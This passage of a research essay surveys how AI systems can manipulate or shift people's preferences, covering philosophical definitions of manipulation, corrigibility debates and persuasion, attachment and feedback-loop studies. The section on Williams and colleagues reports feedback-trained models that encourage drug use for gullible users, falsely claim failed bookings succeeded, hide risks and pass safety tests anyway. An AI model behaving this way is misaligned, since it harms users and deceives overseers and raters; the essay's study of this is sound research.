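One such combination adds up real-time, initial and natural shifts reward, as the penalised recommender did in the 2022 simulation. Over three steps, leaving the usual Bob alone earns 90 and converting him earns −500, so the combination prevents the conversion. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, showing him more theories earns 500 and leaving him alone earns −460, so the combination still allows lock-in.

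Another, more general reason for pessimism is that Bob's recommender and Diana's personal trainer have the same mathematics, so no objective that depends on the mathematics alone can treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues still call themselves cautiously optimistic. People often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose judgement should count, and an AI might learn to make acceptable trade-offs too, even if nobody can say which trade-off is best.

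Kanwal and Tran (2026) ask how an AI should affect the whole course of a person's preferences, rather than which self it should satisfy. They distinguish momentary wants from lasting commitments, which gives Alice's assistant a reason to favour her first request other than that it came first. Her wish to eat well is a commitment about how to live, while her later wish for fast food may be only a passing want. The distinction helps less with Bob, because being a conspiracy theorist can become part of someone's identity.

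Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preferences to be coherent, well grounded in facts and endorsed by the person on reflection. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model can't directly express a preference about which preferences to have. But endorsement isn't enough, because the converted Bob may sincerely endorse his conversion. Requiring factual grounding might exclude his conversion if the conspiracy theories are false, but it doesn't settle Derek's case, because Derek can know exactly what a poet's life would be like for him, want it beforehand and regret it afterwards.

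## Telling teaching from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula can make an AI leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, because Bob's recommender and Diana's personal trainer share the same mathematics. Some people would object that nudging Diana while she is tired is paternalistic. Others would say that the model must have left out whatever distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete model, but doubt that developers could learn everything relevant and express it as rewards. A designer can pick the objective that gives the right answer in a single case, but a social media feed needs a general rule, because anything it shows may push people towards or away from some hobby, holiday or political party. Many attempts to find such a rule start by defining manipulation.

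### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises existing definitions of manipulation around four elements: an incentive to influence the person, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. All four have problems.

A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Having such an incentive is therefore not enough to make a system manipulative. It isn't necessary either, since an untrained system producing random outputs could manipulate someone by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

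Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. They don't mean this as a claim about its mind or moral status. Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as a harmful trick that a system tries once while exploring. But the maths program may also plan its pupils' progress, and some manipulators may not intend to manipulate. According to the philosopher Baron, whom they cite, a person can manipulate others by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it.

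Covertness is a more promising criterion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. This leaves manipulation as influence that people don't know about. However, pupils may not realise that the maths program chose an exercise to correct a particular misconception, and few people would call that manipulation. It is also unclear what people have to know. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender works, so almost everything it does could count as covert.

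Influence can be troubling even when the AI is open about it. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, imagines an AI that likes pink ponies. It admits that it will keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look good, and that it expects the user to come to agree. The commenter thinks this is acceptable because the user can tell the AI to stop. Another commenter expects severe manipulation, because an AI that understands someone well enough could find methods that the person wouldn't recognise as manipulative.

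Harm fails as a criterion because some influence bypasses people's judgement and still seems beneficial. When organ donor forms make donation the default, many more people register, mostly because changing the default takes effort. If we count bypassing their judgement as a harm in itself, we still have to define bypassing. Harm also requires a baseline, since under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

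### Bypassing reason, or not caring about it

Many philosophers describe manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. On one version of this view, a manipulator bypasses the person's reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but don't clearly manipulate them. Conversely, someone can mislead a person by giving them reasons. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent plane crashes.

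Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, proposes looking at how the influencer chooses a method. On his "indifference view", influence is manipulative if it serves to affect someone and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show them reasons. In an example he takes from another philosopher, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks this will win the election. She would still be manipulating them, because she would have used any other method that worked better.

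This view applies to machines without requiring them to have intentions. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. Similarly, a recommender may select an extremist video because it keeps people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch it.

But Klenk's view may count too much influence as manipulation. A music app that plays a song because the listener will probably enjoy it isn't designed to show them reasons either. If we explain a language model's answers by the human ratings it was trained to maximise, even its honest answers might count as manipulative, unless the raters were judging how well it gave reasons. Klenk acknowledges the risk of calling generative AI manipulative too broadly. His view may also miss some bad influence. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist can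 care as much about explaining things as a well-informed expert does.

Klenk suggests applying the view by comparing the method used with the one that someone trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. This in effect replaces the baseline of doing nothing with one of giving a good explanation. He does not specify what revealing reasons involves, so nobody can yet calculate the difference.

### Letting the person decide

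Another option is to ask the people being influenced. Asking them only afterwards won't work because, as Byrnes points out, a brainwashed person will be glad it happened. He thinks people should ideally judge the influence in advance. One commenter suggests that consent can turn manipulation into guidance, therapy or coaching. But another replies that many people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. They consented because they trusted the therapist or coach, which doesn't mean they accepted whatever that person might do.

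Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after they are influenced. A social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. However, the company may profit from ignoring the answers, and people may express some wishes that nobody should fulfil.

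A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a more elaborate idea from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, but warns that this account may be inaccurate. The AI considers every action it could take and the future selves the person might have after each one. It takes an action only if all these selves, taken together, approve of it. Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement that makes them want a world full of paperclips. The self who saw the advertisement would approve, but most of the others would ask what that world is like and hate it, so the AI wouldn't show the advertisement.

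Creating one enthusiastic self is therefore not enough to get the AI's plan approved. Unlike ParetoUD, this method doesn't give each self a veto, so somebody has to decide how much each self counts. Suppose one experience would make a person care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and nothing would shift them the other way. If half the weight goes to selves who have the experience and half to selves who never do, the result is a shift of half a unit. The selves who have the experience might deserve less weight if it is hard to arrange, or more if it is hard to avoid.

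### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong's test for manipulation in *Optimisation in manipulating humans* rescales the candidate reward functions of an AI with the objective

R = Σ Iᵤ · u

where Iᵤ is 1 if the person agrees that the AI should maximise u, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a person wants a library more than a park. The AI can score at most 10 by building the library and 6 by building the park. If we double every score for the park, its maximum becomes 12, although the person's wishes haven't changed. An AI that can't influence the person builds the library in either case. Now suppose the AI can turn the person into a fanatic for either project. It won't influence them under the original scores, but it will make them want the park under the new ones. Armstrong therefore proposes that in an honest learning process, the person's final values shouldn't depend sensitively on the AI's initial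 values.

This test fails for a yes-man, because the AI can propose the library under the original scores and the park under the new ones. The person ends up with the same compliant attitude either way, so we can't detect the manipulation from their final values.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a test that might detect both fanatics and yes-men. If an AI is giving honest counsel, the outcome should depend on whom it is talking to. If it wants pink ponies, everyone it talks to will end up wanting them, whatever they wanted before. But the commenter acknowledges that intelligent people given helpful advice should sometimes reach the same conclusions. A good maths teacher, for example, brings every pupil to the same answer.

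### Explaining without steering

An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its user and keeps the user in control. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong argues that avoiding manipulation requires some knowledge of what people value. His example is a valet whose ageing billionaire employer is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet would do better to choose a representative selection, or to ask what matters to the billionaire and select for that.

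But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or choose photos that show flattery even if the billionaire never admits to valuing it. If the billionaire instead asks what makes a good charity, the valet can influence his values as well as his decision, because many answers would fit the billionaire's vague views.

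Banning particular methods, such as threats and lies, doesn't solve this, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation wouldn't need them. Armstrong concludes that we have to judge an AI by what it leads people to believe or value, which requires some standard for what they ought to believe or value. The standard doesn't have to be complete, and a range of acceptable outcomes might be enough. But once an AI has worked out the standard, he sees little reason not to have the AI pursue those values directly.

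A commenter replies that motives matter too. Suppose an AI persuades the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. This is fine if the AI does it because he is frugal, but manipulative if the reason is that charities are easier for the AI to evaluate that way. Ideally, the AI would tell him about the other views it could persuade him of and ask which method of persuasion he would endorse.

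Armstrong has also argued that explanation and manipulation can look the same to an observer. Good explainers and skilled manipulators both simplify, leave things out and choose what to emphasise, and a manipulator can mislead people using only true statements by choosing their order. The difference is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But an AI rewarded for improving people's understanding is rewarded for producing a particular state of mind.

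One objection is that teachers already measure understanding reasonably well. Armstrong replies that some religious groups consider secular education indoctrination, so even this judgment depends on values. Another suggestion is to choose the facts that would be most useful or surprising to the listener, without aiming at any particular conclusion.

A numerical example from the same discussion shows that better understanding isn't always enough. A gambler thinks one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. If someone shows the gambler many results from the second machine, their estimate for it falls to about 2/3. Their beliefs are now more accurate, but they switch to the first machine, which pays less. Someone who did this on purpose would arguably have manipulated the gambler using only true information.

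Armstrong doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Banning the most extreme methods would still help, and an AI whose values are close to ours has less reason to manipulate us.

### The original user or the current one

Armstrong also asks which version of the billionaire the valet should serve. The billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he has a distorted idea of what he was like then. The valet could follow the man as he is, the man as he was, or the man he thinks he was.

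In the comments, Paul Christiano proposes a test. If an AI were trying to make him value something, he could ask what it was trying to achieve. A corrigible AI would tell him, and stop if he objected. An incorrigible one would have to invent more and more lies as he asked more questions. Christiano thinks this would leave no intermediate cases between corrigible behaviour and elaborate deception. He also thinks that corrigibility is a "basin of attraction", meaning that a nearly corrigible AI will let its user correct its remaining faults. Armstrong replies that an AI could mislead the billionaire while truthfully saying that it was helping him write his will as well as possible.

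Another commenter describes an AI that would pass Christiano's test. It honestly offers to present the best arguments for and against some moral view. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and explains them so clearly that they become very convincing. The user asks questions, gets honest answers and still adopts a mistaken view.

The commenter then asks whether the AI should serve the user as they originally were or as they are now. If corrigibility means serving the original user, a mistake may never be corrected, because the user who could object has already changed their mind. If it means serving the current user, the user can still correct the AI, but the AI can change what they want to correct.

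Christiano chooses the current user because he thinks the basin of attraction doesn't exist otherwise. He wants the AI to change people's values only in the ways they want, so that they do no worse than if they had reflected without it. The commenter worries that small mistakes about what people want could snowball, and that people often have only a vague idea of how they want to change. In that case, the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result.

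Christiano considers this a real but less urgent problem. He finds it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the past few centuries have altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will. The commenter wants AI systems to be at least as good at moral philosophy as they are at persuasion, and both agree that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee this.

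### Legitimate change

A rule that always favoured the original user would stop people from changing for the better. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values without preventing legitimate ones. In her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she likewise argues that human values are malleable, that they can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes.

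For Ammann, the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it happens, whatever the new values are. In her example, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The new value is the same, but Daniel directs the process and can stop or change course at any time. Finley, who falls in love with jazz because a recommender keeps suggesting videos about it, is somewhere between these two cases.

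A commenter objects that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop halfway, just as someone may choose to cross a bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann grants that requiring legitimacy would sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would usually forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She accepts this loss because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks something much worse. She also says self-direction is only a starting point for a full account.

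### Whether people have goals to protect

Byrnes suspects there is no definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI. He thinks our ordinary notion of it depends on the mistaken idea that free will is the ultimate cause of a person's actions. If someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the action back to the liar's will instead of yours. But what people want always has earlier causes, such as hormones, upbringing and conversations. The better an AI can predict how these affect someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision was really theirs.

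We also tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. Byrnes fears that an AI could do the same, gradually changing social norms to suit its goals while counting everything it did as helpful advice.

He reviews existing proposals and finds that none of them solves the problem:

- Max Harms suggests penalising any change in people's values compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage the AI from even discussing the history of philosophy.
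- An AI could guide people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes doesn't know whether such reflection has a definite result, or how to give the kind of AI he studies this goal.
- "Vingean agency" identifies an agent as something whose goals are easier to predict than its actions. But someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them in clever, unpredictable ways.
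- An AI could be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this, but he thinks an AI can't explain something difficult unless it cares whether people understand, and changing what they believe often changes what they want.
- Limiting the AI's impact would also limit good advice, which can have a large impact.
- People could judge which conversations are good, but the AI could gradually change how they judge.

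Some replies defend weaker versions of these ideas. Harms says that his rule protects only what people want for its own sake. Under it, the AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about pigs suffering to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then concedes that his criticism of the rule might be overstated. But the rule requires an AI to distinguish means from ends, and people's ordinary choices often don't reveal which is which.

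Another commenter suggests that the AI should try to make people fully understand the evidence without trying to affect what they conclude. This would avoid the unhelpfulness that worries Byrnes, at least when a fair presentation doesn't depend on the conclusion. A third commenter defines deception without mentioning free will: A gives B false or partial information, which predictably leads B to act on false beliefs in a way that benefits A. This definition works well for lies about a button, but it doesn't cover an AI that changes what B wants without creating false beliefs.

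Several commenters think a precise definition is unnecessary. One suggests telling an AI to avoid whatever its user would consider manipulation and to ask about borderline cases. Byrnes doubts that human judgement would restrain the brain-like AI he studies if it also had long-term goals of its own. He doesn't say whether the same is true of language models.

### Judging a particular case

Someone judging a particular case can ask more limited questions without first defining manipulation.

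| Question | Can we answer it today? |
|---|---|
| Did the AI say anything false? | Often, if the claims are factual and we have a record of them |
| Did it mislead the person with true statements? | In clear cases, but otherwise we have to agree on what a fair selection would be |
| Did the person know about the influence and accept it? | Partly, because people may misunderstand the system or simply agree with the questioner |
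| Did the person approve before and after? | Yes, if someone asked them both times, but we can't ask the people they might otherwise have become |
| Could they stop or reverse the change? | Often for practical obstacles, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel, but less so if they no longer want to stop |
| Does the system change its methods to keep influencing people? | Sometimes, if we can alter the effects of its actions and watch how it responds |
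| Would someone trying to reveal reasons have used the same method? | Only in clear cases, because there is no agreed standard |
| Was the change good for the person? | Not without a baseline and a judgement about what is good for them |

Answering the sixth question requires access to the system, which companies rarely give outsiders. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a company also has little reason to publish evidence that its recommender manipulates people.

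Bob and Diana both object beforehand and approve afterwards, so asking whether they approve doesn't distinguish their cases. The first question does distinguish them if the conspiracy theories are false, because a trainer can encourage Diana to exercise without telling her anything untrue. It may not help with Alice, because the assistant could have soothed her without saying anything false. We would still have to decide whether her original request should have bound the assistant.

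## Checking trained systems for influence

Causal diagrams and the DR-MDP describe the best policy under an objective, which a trained system may never find. To learn what a real system does, researchers have to let people use it, or at least let it talk to simulated people. Such experiments can answer three separate questions:

1. Can the system change people?
2. Does its training reward it for changing them?
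3. Does the change return to the system as feedback or training data?

The answers can differ. For example, a chatbot that its developers never update could change many people but learn nothing from the result. Another chatbot, which learns from ratings, could earn good ones by flattering people who already wanted flattery, without changing them. If the first and third answers are yes, the AI alters what it learns by changing people, even if nothing rewards it for doing so. If the second answer is also yes, further training should strengthen the influence.

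In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen describes several ways to look for influence. Checking whether a model refuses requests to influence people takes the fewest resources. Researchers can also have the model talk to simulated users, ask experts to try to provoke it into influencing people, or read records of real conversations. Gausen prefers randomised trials with people, because people can respond differently to the same argument and influence can build up over repeated conversations.

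### Can AI systems change people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the baseline was an ordinary conversation with an AI rather than no AI.

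| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

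The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

The effects mostly faded. When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among these participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers by 6.6 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

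These were single conversations, or a few on different topics. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in one language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

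At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But their sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues used as a sign of attachment, rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by it. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health.

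An AI can also change people without being designed to persuade or befriend them. A 2026 experiment in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues tested sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, such replies are common in leading systems. They can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in and dependence on the AI.

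People don't accept everything an AI tells them, however. *Tailored to you* (2026), which follows users of personalised models over time, describes two earlier experiments. In one, after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In the other, few people adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

### Changed attitudes and changed values

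Most of these experiments measure stated attitudes. These can change because a person's beliefs change, even if their values don't, as with the woman who eats vegetables for her health. The most persuasive systems worked by supplying many factual claims, so much of the change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured may have come from changed beliefs rather than changed values.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that AI systems change what people want for its own sake, but a value learner that attributes every choice to reward would still record a new preference. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that it had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

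Participants may also say what they think researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with an effect that lasts for months. The donations also support their reply, because those participants gave up real money, though never more than £1.

Kirk and colleagues come closer to measuring a new want, because their participants became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But this was a stated intention, measured after a month of short conversations. People who use an AI for years might lose interest in it or reorganise their lives around it, and a four-week trial can't show which.

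### Does training reward influence?

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to get good ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. They did not instruct it to persuade, so the experiment could show what a system learns by itself. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those that received a clear thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

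The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful ways to raise its ratings.

| Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
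| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Apparent success, because the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks so that the user does it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Real users would not all reward such behaviour. In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This information usually hinted that gameable users were gullible, but the model could still recognise them when Williams and colleagues removed the hint.

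The tested safeguards were unreliable. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

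Standard tests also often failed to reveal the problem. The trained models usually scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, with no difference when only 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on these tests could conclude that the safeguard had worked.

Asking the models about their behaviour, roughly as Paul Christiano proposed in his test for corrigibility, didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to justify harmful replies, the models reliably presented those replies as harmless. When the models could reason before replying, they nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear whether this reasoning reflects how the models chose their replies.

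The four situations involve different kinds of influence. In the therapy conversations, the user already wants approval, and the model earns good ratings by giving it. In the booking task, the model gives the user a false belief. The advice task is closest to the case of Alice's assistant, because it is the only one in which the model first changes what an undecided user does and then benefits from how the user feels afterwards. Williams and colleagues call that task unrealistic, partly because the simulated users enjoy the harmful act and then reward the AI for it.

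The experiment shows that a model can learn such strategies from ordinary feedback training if the feedback rewards them, but not how often real users would reward them. The main results used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and produced no significant further increase in harm, so the experiment also doesn't show whether training can produce slow changes in a person's wants. Similar behaviour appeared in larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

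Some older evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Evaluators are harder to exploit than users in one way, because the model usually knows nothing about them and so can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

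The 2026 persuasion experiments used much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the human weakness Wen and colleagues found persists, because people felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones. The experiments didn't test whether training teaches these models to mislead evaluators. But people rated the unrestricted AI higher than the slower version for the strength of its arguments, how much they learned and how enjoyable it was. Training on those ratings would therefore have favoured the version that changed more minds, although nobody trained a model on them.

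The results of Kirk and colleagues also suggest that a developer who collected ratings after the first conversation would overestimate how engaging people find a warm model in the long run. Training on those ratings would make the model warmer. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on short-term ratings could explain this trend, but so could developers deliberately choosing a warmer style.

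Directly rewarding persuasion makes a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. They used 56,283 further conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change belief most.

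With open models, this added 2.3 points to the average effect of a conversation. It raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger commercial model. For commercial models, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Adapting replies to the individual never had an effect of more than one point, which suggests that an AI doesn't need to know much about someone to change their opinion.

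### Does the change come back?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

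A new group of 50 people then judged faces alongside this network. In each trial, they gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so copying couldn't explain a change in their first answers. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the final block of trials. People who instead saw answers from other humans showed no significant change.

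The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In a separate test, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". The faces then gave no clue to the answer, so the network was right most often if it always gave the more common answer, and it called every set "more sad". When they instead started with the correct answers and switched just enough of them to reach 53%, the network's bias stayed at 3%. A value learner that tries to predict inconsistent human judgements could similarly turn a slight tendency into a strong one, even with no incentive to influence anybody.

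Participants also misjudged how much they had been influenced. In another task, they estimated how many moving dots were travelling to the right, with help from different algorithms. A biased algorithm changed their judgements as much as an accurate one improved them, but they thought the biased one had influenced them less. Tian and colleagues likewise found that people didn't report an improvement that the robot had taught them.

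This experiment stops one step short of a loop. The network learned from one group's answers and influenced a second group, but Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain it on the second group's answers. A judgement about faces is also far from a value, although in another experiment, people became more likely to pick white men as financial managers after seeing AI-generated pictures of them.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens if the loop continues. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate a fixed quantity. Each user makes a new measurement at every step, reports their overall estimate to the AI and receives the AI's combined estimate in return. The AI gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The users' mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent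 evidence, although it already includes their own. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate fails to reach the truth, with probability 1, if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how much the weight of a piece of evidence grows when it passes from the users to the AI and back. If this value is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a steady amount, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. But people may trust an AI less if they know it combines many opinions, and they can check facts elsewhere. The model also covers only beliefs about a fixed truth, so it doesn't describe people whose values are still forming.

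They also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, who at each step consulted an authority that summarised everyone's views. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people converged on extreme positions on all four topics tested. Their instructions specified how much to trust the authority, so real people may respond differently.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real conversations is more interesting but harder to interpret. It comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend of that variety when a new version of a model replaced an old one, because most other causes would act gradually. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could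 examine.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures suggested new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. A new version may also attract different tasks. Above all, nobody outside the company could see whether changes in users' ideas had affected the new versions' training data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for randomised trials.

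### A test of all three questions

A single experiment could answer all three questions if it followed the same people over time and trained a model on what they said. It could work as follows:

1. Measure people's beliefs and wants, including through choices that cost them something.
2. Randomly assign some of them to use a model M for several months, and the rest to a baseline such as no AI.
3. Repeat the measurements during this period and some months after it ends.
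4. Ask both groups to rate the same new set of replies. Train one copy of M on the users' ratings, giving M₁, and another on the baseline group's ratings, giving M₀.
5. Give M, M₀ and M₁ to new people and measure how much each model changes them.

Let I(M) be the average difference between people who use M and people in the baseline group. If I(M) isn't zero, the model can change people. If I(M₀) is larger than I(M), training on the ratings of people whom M has not influenced makes the model more influential. If I(M₁) differs from I(M₀), the changes M caused in its users have affected how much the next model changes other people.

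Suppose I(M) is 4 points, I(M₀) is 5 and I(M₁) is 7. Training on ratings then adds 1 point by itself, and using raters whom M has already changed adds another 2. Since both groups rate the same replies, M can't cause this second difference by choosing what to ask. The test therefore separates the human's learning from the AI's choice of evidence, which is like the child's choice of which parent to ask.

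The increase from M to M₀ could still be a side effect of making the model clearer. To check, researchers could compare replies that are equally accurate and useful, and see whether raters prefer the ones that change their minds more. They would also have to look at more than averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The test can't show whether any of the changes were legitimate.

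Existing studies each cover part of this design.

| Study | Participants | Can the system change people? | Does training reward it? | Does the change return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 people | Yes, in attitudes and small donations | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 people | Yes, in attitudes | Yes, but the researchers chose persuasion as the reward | Once, through the reward model |
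| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 people | Yes, in attachment to the AI | Suggested by early ratings | Not tested |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Only in simulation | Yes, if some users reward it | Yes, in simulation |
| Glickman and Sharot | 1,401 people | Yes, in judgements | Not tested | In part, from one group to another |
| Qiu and colleagues | Simulated agents and records of 167,062 users | Suggested by the records | Not tested | Assumed in the model, suggested by the records |

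Of these, the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to a complete test. They had a control group, used real people's changes of belief to train a reward model, and showed that the reward model made later conversations with other people more persuasive. In the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A complete test would require training on ordinary ratings instead of belief change, and comparing ratings from people the AI had influenced with ratings from people it hadn't.

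Such a test would be expensive. Even with 2,782 people in the 2026 follow-up, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The difference between M₁ and M₀ might be even smaller, so detecting it months later would probably take many more people. Williams and colleagues also point to ethical problems with training a model on real users when it may learn to harm them. Using milder topics would reduce the risk, but researchers would learn less about the changes that matter most.

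As Qiu and colleagues point out, companies with their own chatbots are in the best position to run the test because they can assign users to different versions and follow them for a long time. Researchers elsewhere could measure changes in people under realistic conditions by using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers. But they would still need their own model to find out what happens when the altered feedback becomes training data.
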